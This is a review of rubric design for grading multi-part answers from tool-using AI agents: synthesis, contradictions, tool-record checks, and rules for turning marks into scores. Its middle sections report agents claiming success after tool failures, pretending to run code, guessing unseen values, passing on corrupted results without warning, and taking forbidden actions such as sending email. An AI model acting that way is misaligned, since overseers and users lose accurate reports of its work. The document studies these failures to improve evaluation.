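| Numerical accuracy | 83.6% | 0.832 |
| Handling of compound queries | 87.9% | 0.734 |
| Usefulness (124 answers) | 68.5% | 0.464 |

Corrected for chance, the judges' agreement was somewhat lower on compound queries than on numbers, but far higher than on usefulness. However, the compound-query score depends on the marks for each part as well as on synthesis, and those marks may account for much of the agreement.

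Sharma and colleagues found that model judges and human experts disagreed slightly more often about synthesis and references than about other categories, relative to the number of criteria in each. Granqvist and colleagues found that human raters agreed most on completeness and least on whether the drug-discovery assistant had kept to its scope, so synthesis is not the only quality that raters find hard to judge consistently.

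Specific instructions seem to help judges agree. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 3,079 Chinese financial reports to derive requirements for what each type of report should analyse, but not what it should conclude. Two automated judging systems reached a kappa of 0.71 on the resulting checks. Han and colleagues found that splitting broad qualities into many general items barely changed agreement among five model judges. When experts also listed what a good report on each topic should contain, agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.55 on a scale similar to kappa.

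Zhao and colleagues give raters a guiding question, a good and a bad example, and pointers to the passages to inspect. For the buyer's query, the question might be "Does the contract advice depend on what the agent found about the two firms?", with Z as the good example, Y as the bad one, and a pointer to the final paragraph. Before using such an aid, Zhao and colleagues' annotators check that the question targets the right quality and that the examples fit it.

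So the objection is partly right. Raters can agree on whether Z gives the new factory as a reason for choosing B but may well disagree on whether it is a good reason, since a new factory could also mean new debts. A rubric can separate these judgments by having raters decide first whether the answer states a link, and then how well that link supports the conclusion. Raters need to know something about the subject to make the second judgment.

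### Queries that need no synthesis

Some queries ask for several unrelated things. A plain list of three facts fully answers "What was Firm A's 2025 revenue, who runs the firm, and where is its head office?", so the rater should mark synthesis as not applicable. Marking it as failed would penalize the agent for a sensible answer and might encourage developers to build agents that pad lists with pointless connections.

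As with the list of parts, the rubric writer should settle this before anyone reads an answer. Otherwise a rater might decide that synthesis doesn't apply to W because W contains no recommendation. Kim and colleagues guard against a similar mistake in their score for compound queries by treating a requirement that the answer ignores as missing and giving it zero.

Borderline cases depend on what the user reveals. If the buyer asks only for the two revenues but adds, "I have to pick one of them as a supplier", a comparison would be welcome even though the buyer didn't ask for one. The comparison belongs with the implied points and isn't counted as one of the parts.

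A rubric needs a rule for how a criterion that doesn't apply affects the final score. Kim and colleagues share its weight among the remaining criteria. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), in which model judges grade health agents for patients, instead gives a default score of 4 out of 5, where 3 is a pass. This keeps every answer on the same set of criteria, but it can distort the average. If synthesis doesn't apply and an answer scores 2 on each of two other criteria, the default raises its average from 2 to 2.7, while an answer with two scores of 5 drops to 4.7. Sharing the weight avoids this distortion, so it is the better choice when only some queries in a set call for synthesis.

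## Judging whether the parts agree with each other and with the tool results

Answer X would do well on the checks so far, because it covers every part of the buyer's query and gives a reason for its recommendation. Raters have to look for its contradiction separately.

### Three checks

Raters can compare the parts of an answer with each other, a conclusion with the figures it's based on, and the whole answer with the tool record. In answer X, parts 2 and 4 name different firms as the faster grower. X's conclusion also conflicts with the figures, because it recommends A based on growth, but A grew 10% and B grew 15%.

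A conclusion can conflict with its figures even when the parts of the answer agree with each other. Suppose an agent correctly reports that A's revenue rose from 400 to 440 million dollars and B's from 200 to 230 million, then names A as the faster grower and recommends A for that reason. The comparison and the recommendation match, so the rater will find the mistake only by calculating the growth rates, which are 10% for A and 15% for B.

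An answer can also be fully consistent with itself and still misreport the tool results, as in the earlier case of the agent that swapped the two growth rates. The rater needs the tool record to see that mistake, unless the answer also gives both years' revenues.

Agents also misreport tool failures. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because of a missing file or a crashed program. Human raters compared 3,600 replies with the record of the failure. When the models had no special instructions, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that had not happened and 28.3% contained details the model could not have known. The claim that "the tests pass" after a crashed test run is consistent with the rest of the reply, so raters can detect the error only by checking the record.

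Those rates overstate how often models make false claims on ordinary requests, because many of the tasks put pressure on the model. Among the three models tested first, false claims of success reached 85% when the user demanded a definite choice but were near zero when the user simply asked. Zhu and colleagues report no second rater, so we don't know how much another person would have agreed with the ratings. False claims fell to 0.8% when the model had to fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

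*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that many tests of tool use score only whether the final answer is correct. These tests give the same score to an invented figure and an honest report that the tool failed. A separate check of the answer against the tool record tells them apart.

Dividing the work into separate checks seems to catch more errors. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used model judges, each checking for one type of error, to read the logs of 59 research agent runs in which people had already labelled 281 errors. Together, the specialised judges found 267 of these errors, while a single judge checking for every type found at most 154. These counts exclude false alarms, which a group of judges has more chances to raise.

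### How well people find contradictions

Readers can miss a contradiction in a long text, though it is often obvious once someone points it out. For *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), two experts read 140 samples, each with a planted contradiction. In 100 of these, a document contradicted itself or another document, and the experts marked 84 of those 100 as contradictory. A second look confirmed that the other 16 were contradictory too.

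The experts marked only 17 of 40 "conditional" contradictions, in which statements conflict only when a further statement is considered. Some of the other 23 may have been badly made, so this result could understate the experts' ability. Conditional contradictions can easily occur in a multi-part answer. For example, part 1 might say that firm A has larger revenue than firm B, while part 4 argues that a long contract should go to the larger firm and then recommends B. These three statements conflict only when taken together. The household report that Zhao and colleagues found has a similar fault, because its income shares add up to well over 100%.

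High agreement between raters doesn't prove that they found every contradiction. In *LegalWiz* (2025), annotators agreed on 96% of their judgments about whether synthetic legal documents contradicted themselves, but two people can agree because both overlooked the same sentence.

Readers find more inconsistencies when something directs their attention. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour when a browser extension highlighted suspect claims. The editors were checking claims against other articles, which takes more searching than checking a single answer. None of these studies used agents' answers, so they give only a rough idea of what raters would miss.

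### Comparing the parts step by step

Raters can direct their own attention by listing an answer's claims before they compare them. A grading prompt in *ParaAgent* (2026) names the details that must match when a judge compares a claim with tool results: the entity, source, date, value, relationship, status and any important qualifiers. The same details are useful for comparing one part with another:

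1. Go through the answer part by part and write down each name, number, date and direction of change, along with what it refers to. "15%" is too little, whereas "B's revenue growth, 2024 to 2025: 15%" is enough.
2. Wherever two parts mention the same thing, compare the entries.
3. Redo any calculation the answer depends on, including totals and shares.
4. For each conclusion, find the stated reason and check that the entries support it.
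5. Look up the important entries in the tool record.

In X, parts 2 and 4 give different answers for the faster grower. A grader would notice the problem with the household shares at step 3, and at step 4 would notice that the answer argues for the larger firm but recommends the smaller one.

The rater should finish the list before choosing a score. Kim and colleagues require their model judges to check the answer's values against the health records and write down the results before scoring. This is meant to stop a judge from picking a score first and then finding reasons for it, which human raters can also do.

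### Differences that are not contradictions

Even experts differ on what counts as a contradiction. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), five experts rated how strongly 30 claims from biology papers conflicted with other research. The correlation between two experts' ratings averaged only 0.58, where 1 would mean their ratings rose and fell together perfectly. A rubric can prevent some of this disagreement by including examples of acceptable differences.

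| Statements in one answer | Contradiction? |
|---|---|
| "A's revenue was 440 million dollars." "A sells about 0.4 billion dollars a year." | No. The second figure is rounded. |
| "B grew faster." "A added more revenue." | No. B grew by a larger percentage, but A added 40 million dollars and B added 30 million. |
| "B's revenue was 200 million in 2024." "B's revenue was 230 million in 2025." | No. The dates differ. |
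| "One article puts B's 2025 revenue at 230 million and another at 210 million." | No. The answer openly reports a conflict between its sources. |
| "B's 2025 revenue was 230 million." "With 2025 revenue of 210 million, B is the smaller firm." | Yes. The agent switched sources without telling the reader. |

X was close to being consistent. If the agent had written "Choose Firm A, because it added more revenue", its reason would have been true and part 2 could have stayed as it was. The rater should still grade what the agent wrote, not the best argument it could have made.

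Differences in scope or date excuse a mismatch only if the reader can see them. If an answer gives a company's revenue as 200 million in one place and 230 million in another, with no years, the rater may be able to work out what the agent meant from the tool record, but the reader doesn't have that record. A sensible rule is to mark a contradiction whenever an ordinary reader would take two conflicting statements to be about the same thing.

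Rounding two close figures can make an answer appear to contradict itself. If the firms had grown 14.6% and 15.4%, an answer could state that both grew 15% and also that one grew faster. The rater should treat that as poor presentation, not as a contradiction.

### The critical-failure gate in the health check-up rubric

Kim and colleagues fail an answer that contains a contradiction, whatever its other merits. Their model judges score seven qualities and also tag critical failures, and a single tag fails the answer. The tags cover wrong values and arithmetic (such as an invented number or a trend in the wrong direction), unsafe medical statements, missing evidence, and off-topic replies.

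Two of the tags mark contradictions, one within an answer and the other between the parts of a compound answer. The failures are recorded separately from the weighted score, so an answer with a serious error could earn high marks for coverage and usefulness and still fail.

The two tags overlap because a contradiction between parts is also a contradiction within the answer, so X could receive either or both. The choice of tags affects the count of each fault but not whether X fails. A rubric for the buyer's query could reserve the within-answer tag for contradictions inside a single part.

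The primary judge failed 18 of the 120 single-agent answers and 16 of the 120 multi-agent answers. It tagged one contradiction between parts in the single-agent answers and none in the multi-agent answers. The within-answer tag had the same counts.

One case is far too few to show that either setting is more consistent. If only one of 240 answers contains a fault, chance would put it in the single-agent group half the time. At 95% confidence, finding no faults in 120 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.0%, and finding one with a rate of up to about 4.6%. If the true rates were 1% and 0.5%, a study would need roughly 4,700 answers from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

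Single-agent answers also tended to have fewer parts that could conflict, because only one agent ran per query. In both settings, before any judge saw the answer, the system deleted sentences whose values for a given year did not match the health record. This probably removed some contradictions, so the counts are weak evidence about agents that lack such a filter.

It is also unclear how many contradictions the judge missed. The study's two human evaluators chose which answer they preferred but did not assign tags. A test aimed at contradictions could have people check a sample of untagged answers, and could also include queries on which the sources disagree.

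### A rubric in which "consistent" means "on topic"

In one experiment from *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI*, Nathan, Guha and Kumar (2026) counted a response as complete only if it was valid and consistent. They study systems that answer business questions from call-centre databases and transcripts. A model judge compared three responses to each query, marked each as valid or invalid and as consistent or inconsistent, then scored completeness and freedom from irrelevant detail from 1 to 7.

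A response is "consistent" in this rubric if it answers the question asked, so the severe penalty is not for contradiction. X would pass, and could then score 7 for completeness. The judge's instructions also say not to focus on whether numbers are correct, because the judge has no reference figures. They include two sample responses about what share of calls went to a supervisor, one giving 12.3% and the other 0.11%, and label both valid and consistent.

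The ordering makes sense for staying on topic, because a long, detailed response to the wrong question should not earn credit for its detail. But it also produces some odd scores. An error message gets 1 for completeness but 7 for freedom from irrelevant detail, so its average is 4, the same as a middling answer's. Nathan and colleagues avoid this problem by first disqualifying invalid and off-topic responses. They then compare the rest on completeness and use irrelevant detail only to break ties.

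The same ordering would work badly if "consistent" meant free of contradiction. X would drop to the lowest completeness score despite answering every part, and a developer who saw that score would look for a missing part. It is better to leave the completeness marks unchanged and record the contradiction separately, as Kim and colleagues do.

### Should raters see the tool record?

Raters need the tool record to check an answer against the tool results, though they can compare the answer's parts without it. No study here gave the same human raters the same answers with and without the record, so there is only indirect evidence on whether raters would find enough extra errors to justify the time spent reading it.

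*When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong* (Shourya, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the agent was right. Its test, TRACE, contains 566 conversations in which language models play the user, the agent and the tools. In the hardest cases, the agent makes an error that the user doesn't notice, such as confirming that an email has gone out when it is stuck. An automatic method that estimates user satisfaction caught at most 2% of these cases. A method that also considers the tools and the agent's behaviour caught 32% or 42%, depending on the model used.

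A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, achieved the best result on these cases, 70%, but was less accurate than the broader method on easier conversations. Shourya and colleagues compared automatic methods and did not test what happens when a grader gains or loses access to the tool record.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems more direct. A model judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the robustness failures (failures to recover from tool errors) that a fuller grading system caught. The judge received the full transcript with every tool call, along with the grading program's code, and lacked only the servers' own logs and snapshots of the agent's workspace after the run. The paper nevertheless calls the judge's approach "trajectory-opaque", which suggests that it saw only the final result.

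The result therefore shows how much a grader can miss even with the tool record. The fuller system found the safety violations by searching the inputs to tool calls for forbidden text. The model judge had the same inputs, but it matched text unreliably and its output sometimes excused the agent's actions. The safety figure is imprecise because it is based on only 27 violations, 12 of which were missed. The violations were also forbidden actions, such as sending an email during a task that only involved sorting messages, rather than contradictions in an answer. It seems reasonable to use a program for exact matching and reserve human graders for questions of meaning.

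Raters cannot detect some faults from the answer alone. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples from a small study. One agent pretended to run code when it added up racing drivers' points. Another reached the correct total but did the sum without the code tool that the task required.

However, the record of the successful run was over 400,000 tokens long. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 300,000 words, which would take around 20 hours to read. That is too much to expect of a grader for one score. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents by spot-checking instead of full review.

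People miss errors even when they can check the agent's record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In one task, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Six times the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it, and only three of the six people noticed.

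In the last study, people took about four minutes to judge each answer. They were right 73% of the time with the standard display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the record. Half the answers were wrong, and the published figures imply that people using the new display accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers they saw. They were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the standard display.

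People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. In the second study, they identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that raters should use the record to check particular claims instead of judging whether the process as a whole looks reasonable.

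A good display can also save time. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people took an average of 44.0 seconds to answer questions about coding agents' records with a visual display and 99.7 seconds with ordinary logs.

Raters should therefore have the tool record but consult it selectively. They can compare the parts first, then look up the claims that the conclusion depends on and any statement by the agent that it checked or completed something. For the buyer's query, they would look up four revenue figures, the factory's opening date and the managers' explanation for B's growth. These six look-ups are manageable if someone has linked each claim to its tool result.

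The record shows what the tools returned, which may be wrong or incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that returned 20 of 4,772 matching documents with the message "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that wrongly reported 20 matches would pass a check against that record. In a related test, changing only the wording of tool results switched all 90 of the automatic verifiers' verdicts on unsupported answers from acceptance to rejection.

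*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents sometimes questioned a corrupted tool result, and even mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the corrupted one without a warning. Under the grading prompt in *ParaAgent*, a wrong tool result counts as faithfully reported if the answer matches what the tool returned. That is fair to an agent that had no way of knowing the result was wrong, but a rater who sees that the agent had doubts should mark the missing warning as the agent's fault.

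## Turning the marks into a one-to-five score

After checking the four answers to the buyer's query, a rater has a set of marks for each one. W leaves out the recommendation, X contradicts itself, Y gives advice that ignores the findings, and Z has no fault. The study still needs a rule for turning these marks into a score from one to five. Published rules would rank W, X and Y differently, so choosing a rule means deciding which fault matters most.

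The calculations below treat the buyer's four numbered lines as four parts. Counting the two revenues separately would be more precise but would change the results only slightly.

### One scale for all three qualities

The simplest rule is a single scale with a description for each level. The level descriptions below are illustrative and do not come from a published rubric.

| Score | The answer (illustration) |
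|---|---|
| 5 | Answers every part, uses its findings to support its conclusion, and contradicts neither itself nor the tool results. |
| 4 | Has only minor faults, such as a reason that needs more explanation or a mismatch that does not affect the conclusion. |
| 3 | Has one serious fault: it leaves out some parts (fewer than half), or its conclusion uses none of its findings, or it contains a contradiction that affects the conclusion. |
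| 2 | Has two of these serious faults, or leaves out half of the parts. |
| 1 | Has all three serious faults, or leaves out more than half of the parts. |

Z gets a 5. W, X and Y each get a 3, for different reasons that the score does not show. The three answers also carry different risks for the buyer, who can see that W is incomplete and ask again, but might act on X.

Moving contradictions down to level 2 would separate X from the other two, but a 2 could then mean either a contradiction or several missing parts. Any single five-level scale has this problem, because faults can combine in many more than five ways.

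### Three separate scales

Separate scales keep the faults apart, but even one quality can be hard to describe level by level. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VizRAG*, built a system that retrieves passages and draws diagrams of how the facts in them relate before a model writes the answer. This is close to a tool-using agent, though the steps are fixed. A model judge scored the answers on six qualities from 0 to 100, with five levels for each. The levels for comprehensiveness are roughly these:

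| Level | Points | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–20 | Leaves out key parts of the question |
| 2 | 20–40 | Misses many important aspects |
| 3 | 40–60 | Covers the main aspects, with some omissions |
| 4 | 60–80 | Covers most aspects, with few omissions |
| 5 | 80–100 | Covers every aspect |

W could fit three of these levels because it leaves out a key part of the request (level 1), covers the main facts but has an omission (level 3), and covers most of the parts with one gap (level 4). A score of exactly 60 also belongs to two levels. Counting parts removes most of the doubt, because raters who use the same list of parts can easily agree that W answers three out of four.

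The names of the scales can mislead too. In Wei and colleagues' scoring instructions, "consistency" measures whether the components of an answer connect and support each other, which is closer to synthesis, while "logical coherence" covers whether the answer avoids contradicting itself.

As another illustration, three scales for the buyer's query might look like this, with scores of 2 and 4 for cases in between.

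| Score | Completeness | Synthesis | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Answers every part | Bases its conclusions on its findings and explains how | Has no contradiction |
| 3 | Answers half of the parts | Uses its findings for only some conclusions, or uses them wrongly | Has a contradiction on a side detail |
| 1 | Answers no part | Uses none of its findings | Has a contradiction that affects the conclusion |

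W then scores 4, 3 and 5 for completeness, synthesis and consistency. X scores 5, 3 and 1, and Y scores 5, 1 and 5. A developer can see from these scores what went wrong with each answer. If the study averages the three scores, W gets 4.0, X 3.0 and Y 3.7, and readers again can't tell the faults apart.

Separate scales don't guarantee separate judgments. The judge in the study by Wei and colleagues also compared VizRAG's answers with those of an older system, GraphRAG. VizRAG's win rates for comprehensiveness, consistency and logical coherence were within five percentage points of one another on each of five datasets. VizRAG may be better in all three ways, but the win rates would also be this close if the judge had formed one general impression and used it for all three.

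### Starting from the share of parts answered

Sumit and colleagues gave the raters in their study of novels some arithmetic to follow. After marking the parts of a question, the rater works out the highest score the answer can get:

ceiling = 2 + 8 × (parts answered ÷ parts asked)

An answer that covers everything can reach 10, one that covers half can reach 6, and one that covers nothing can reach 2. The rater then makes deductions, down to a minimum of 1.0.

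| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Wrong part | 1.0 |
| Partly answered part | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Minor error | 0.5 |
| Invented detail | 0.3 |
| Missing link between the passages | 1.0, or 0.5 for a thin link |
| Vagueness where the book is concrete | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Padding | up to 0.5 |

W answers three of the four parts, so its ceiling is 2 + 8 × 3/4 = 8.0, and it has no deductions. X and Y both have a ceiling of 10. X loses 1.0 for a wrong part and Y loses 1.0 for a missing link, so both get 9.0. Z gets 10.0.

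Finally, the rater checks the total against a named band and can move it by up to 0.5, with a written reason. W's 8.0 falls in the "very good" band, although Sumit and colleagues describe even answers in the lower "good" band as covering every part. The largest adjustment would lower W only to 7.5, which is still "good". The formula better suits Sumit and colleagues' own questions, which average 17 words. Omitting one part of a two-part question lowers the score by 4 points.

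The formula has a more serious problem if a wrong part counts as answered. An agent then loses 8/n points for a missing part, where n is the number of parts, and always 1.0 for a wrong part. With four parts, an agent loses 2.0 points for admitting it cannot choose between the suppliers and 1.0 for picking one for a false reason. A wrong guess scores higher than an admitted gap whenever the query has fewer than eight parts. If the guess also includes an invented detail, which adds a 0.3 deduction, it still scores higher with six parts or fewer.

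On a stricter reading of the rule, a wrong part doesn't count as answered. X's ceiling would then be 8.0, and the deduction would lower its score to 7.0, below W's. Some raters may have read the rule this way. One answer about *Persuasion* explained the wrong event, and two of its four scores were 1.0, which is the score under the stricter reading for an answer whose only part is wrong. The other two were 6.25 and 7.5.

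A rubric should therefore specify whether a wrong part counts towards the ceiling. The stricter reading is better for grading agents because it makes guessing risky. With four parts, a wrong guess loses 3.0 points and an admitted gap loses 2.0, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than one-third likely to be right.

The equivalent for a one-to-five scale is:

ceiling = 1 + 4 × (parts answered ÷ parts asked)

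This gives exactly half the original ceiling, so the deductions should be halved too. On the more lenient reading, W gets 4.0, X and Y get 4.5, and Z gets 5.0. If raters can give only whole numbers, X and Y have to tie with either W at 4 or Z at 5. A study that uses this rule should therefore allow half points.

### Weighted checklists

Sharma and colleagues use a weighted checklist. For each of 101 research requests, experts wrote 20 to 43 criteria and gave each criterion a weight from −5 to 5.

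| Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Critically important: without it, the answer is fundamentally flawed |
| 2 or 3 | Important, but not essential |
| 1 | Slightly important |
| −1 | A minor fault |
| −2 or −3 | A significant error |
| −4 or −5 | An error that makes the answer harmful or invalidates its reasoning |

A negative criterion describes a fault, so an answer loses points by meeting it. The judge marks each criterion 1 if the answer satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. The score is:

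score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of the positive weights

In one example, the user asks whether social media has done more good or harm. The answer can earn 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for mentioning laws or regulation, and it can lose 4 for sweeping claims without citations. An answer that covers five areas, mentions no laws or regulation, and partly commits the fault gets 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points. Dividing by the 8 available points gives 0.375.

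The buyer's query could have six criteria of equal weight: one for each part, one for synthesis and one for consistency.

| Criterion | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Faster grower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Recommendation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Synthesis | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score with half marks** | **0.75** | **0.67** | **0.83** | **1.00** |
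| **Score without half marks** | **0.67** | **0.50** | **0.83** | **1.00** |

W gets half a mark for synthesis because it links its findings but never applies them to the contract. X gets half a mark for a recommendation with a false reason, and another half for using an earlier finding the wrong way round. X's last mark is 0 because of the contradiction.

W now beats X, whereas X beat W under the lenient reading of the ceiling rule. X made only one mistake, but it lowers three marks, and W's omission lowers two. If the rubric counted each fault once, W would lose only the mark for recommendation, X only the one for consistency, and Y only the one for synthesis, so all three would score 0.83. The differences between their scores in this example therefore come entirely from counting some faults more than once.

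The weights can also change the order. Suppose the recommendation counts r times as much as each of the other criteria. W then earns 4.5 weighted points and X earns 3.5 + 0.5r, so X ranks above W when r is greater than 2. A rubric writer who thinks the recommendation is three times as important as a revenue figure would therefore rank X, the self-contradictory answer, above W, the incomplete one, perhaps without intending to.

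Whether a criterion rewards a merit or penalises a fault also affects the score. An empty answer contains no contradiction, so in the table above it would earn a mark for consistency and score 0.17. Rewriting the criterion as "contradicts itself", with a negative weight, avoids this. The score can then fall below zero, so a study that converts it to the one-to-five scale, as 1 + 4 × score, should set a minimum of 1.

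A long checklist tends to favour long answers. Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and score, of about 0.24 to 0.28, for two of the three research agents they tested. They think this is partly because longer reports contain more useful information, but they did not compare reports of different lengths with the same content.

### Should raters give half marks?

Sharma and colleagues compared grading on three levels (satisfied, partly satisfied, not satisfied) with grading on two. For the two-level version, they counted "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied". Model judges produced these scores:

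| Research agent (2025) | Three levels | Two levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.677 | 0.615 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.067 |
| Perplexity | 0.566 | 0.487 | 0.079 |

Every agent scored lower without half marks, but the ranking stayed the same. The gap between first and last grew slightly, from 0.111 to 0.128. With only three agents, though, there were few ways the ranking could have changed.

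Removing half marks makes a rubric stricter about merits and more lenient about faults, so two-level grading isn't always stricter overall. In the social media example, the partly present fault subtracts 2 points under three-level grading but nothing under two-level grading, so the score rises from 0.375 to 0.625.

The largest effect was on agreement between the model judges and nine human experts. Sharma and colleagues measured it with the macro F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For each possible verdict, the score combines the share of the judge's verdicts that matched the experts' with the share of the experts' verdicts that the judge matched, then averages the results across verdicts. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell agents apart.

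That conclusion is too strong, because merging two verdicts removes every disagreement between them and so was bound to improve agreement somewhat. Guessing also scores higher with fewer verdicts, at 0.5 on two levels and about 0.33 on three if all verdicts are equally common. Measured from those baselines, the judges on average covered 46% of the distance to perfect agreement on two levels and 32% on three. Three-level grading still does worse, but by less than the raw figures suggest. The experiment also compared people with models, so it doesn't show how well people would agree with each other about half marks.

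The wording of a criterion affects agreement too. Adding short examples in brackets raised agreement by one to four percentage points, but when a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. A few concrete examples from the rubric's author seem more useful than a long explanation.

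*DR. BENCH* (2025) has a good compromise between allowing half marks on every check and forbidding them. Most rubrics do one or the other. Its reviewers added a "partial" option only to checks that have a real middle case, and they defined what it meant each time. Each of the 214 research tasks has at least eight checks, worth 30 points in total, and a model judge applied them. For the buyer's query, "gives both revenues" could have a partial mark for giving one, and "recommends a firm" could have one for a recommendation without a reason, but "contradicts itself" doesn't need one.

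### Averages, gates and caps

When marks are averaged, strengths make up for weaknesses. X keeps most of its points because its revenues, comparison and explanation are all correct, although its advice would send the buyer to the wrong firm for a false reason. A gate prevents this by failing any answer that has a specified fault.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) tests search agents on 130 tasks, and a model judge marks the answers against a tree of pass-or-fail checks, some of which are critical. An answer that fails any critical check under a heading gets 0 for that heading. Otherwise, its score for the heading is the average of the other checks. In a task about furnishing a room, for example, staying within the budget is critical, while each of five pieces of furniture earns partial credit. Critical checks don't count toward the average, so an agent earns no points just for keeping to the budget.

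For the buyer's query, consistency could be the critical check, and the average could cover the four parts and synthesis. Without half marks, W passes three of these five checks and gets 0.60, Y gets 0.80, Z gets 1.00 and X gets 0. The gate in Kim and colleagues' health check-up rubric is gentler because it leaves the weighted score unchanged.

A cap is a compromise between a gate and an average. The 100-point rubric that Sumit and colleagues used for their reference answers caps the score at 40 if an answer invents an event, character or quotation, 30 if it wrongly rejects the premise of the question, and 20 if it answers a different question. A one-to-five rubric could cap any answer with a serious contradiction at 2. X would get a 2, and an answer that contradicted itself and skipped most of the query could still score lower.

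Another option is to rank the criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes an automated grader that separates hard rules from graded principles. An answer gets one point for each hard rule it meets. The principles add a fraction less than 1, so they can only separate answers that meet the same number of rules. Suppose the buyer's query had five hard rules, which were to answer each of the four parts and to avoid contradictions. Y and Z would meet all five, and synthesis would put Z ahead. W and X would each meet four, if X's recommendation counts as an answer. This method suits a query with firm requirements, but even excellent synthesis could not make up for one missing detail.

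Multiplying scores makes a weakness in one quality reduce the credit for all the others. *DR. BENCH* multiplies a quality score by a measure of how well the report keeps to its topic and by a small bonus for trustworthy sources. Kimi-K2 had the highest quality score of the thirteen systems but came fourth overall, mainly because it kept to the topic less well. The topic measure relies partly on how often the report uses keywords chosen by experts, which seems a weak reason to reorder the systems.

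The rule should also cover mistakes that cause other mistakes. If the agent that swapped the two growth rates also explains A's supposed lead, parts 2, 3 and 4 are all wrong. Under the lenient ceiling rule on a one-to-five scale, the answer gets 3.5 if it loses half a point for each wrong part, or 4.5 if only the original mistake counts. *Mind2Web 2* has a harsher option for steps that depend on each other, in which one failure cancels the credit for everything after it. The answer would then earn credit only for part 1 and score 2.0. It makes sense to count all three wrong parts in a score that represents the buyer's experience, because the buyer receives three wrong answers. A developer tracing faults in the agent should count only the original mistake.

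The table below converts all these results to a one-to-five scale.

| Rule | W: no recommendation | X: contradiction | Y: no synthesis | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scale | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of three scales | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Ceiling, wrong part counts as answered | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ceiling, wrong part does not count | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Checklist with half marks | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
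| Checklist without half marks | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Gate for contradictions, then average | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Z always comes first, but X's score ranges from 1.0 to 4.5. A score of 4 from one study therefore can't be compared with a 4 from another unless both used the same rule. For advice that someone will act on, a gate or cap for serious contradictions seems the best choice, because a reader may not notice them. It should apply only to contradictions that affect the conclusion. Otherwise a mismatch in a minor detail could give a useful answer a low score.

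### Partial credit or full success

All of these rules give some credit for unfinished work. The alternative is to count only answers that meet every requirement. *Mind2Web 2* reports both partial completion, which is the average score over all tasks, and the success rate, which is the share of tasks with a perfect score.

| Who did the tasks (mid-2025) | Partial completion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
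| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Claude Research | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| People (30 of the tasks) | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The best agent earned more than half of the available credit but fully completed only 28% of the tasks. People showed a similar gap between partial credit and full completion, so it isn't unique to AI systems. The agents tested are now well out of date.

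Newer agents have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 900 research questions, many of which ask for a complete list. A model judge compared each list with the correct one. The partial-credit measure was an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's items that are correct with the share of correct items it found. The top agent, Gemini Deep Research, averaged 81.9 out of 100, but only 66.1% of its answers were fully correct. An agent that finds three of four items and adds no false ones scores about 86 on this measure, but its answer is not counted as fully correct.

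The two measures can even disagree about which system is better:

| System | Average F1 | Fully correct | Fully incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 73.2 | 59.4% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.9 | 56.6% | 12.8% |

GPT-5 High gave more perfect answers than Gemini 3 Pro, but also more worthless ones. The difference in perfect answers is within the margin of error, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who needs a complete list might choose GPT-5 High, while someone who plans to check and extend the list might prefer Gemini 3 Pro.

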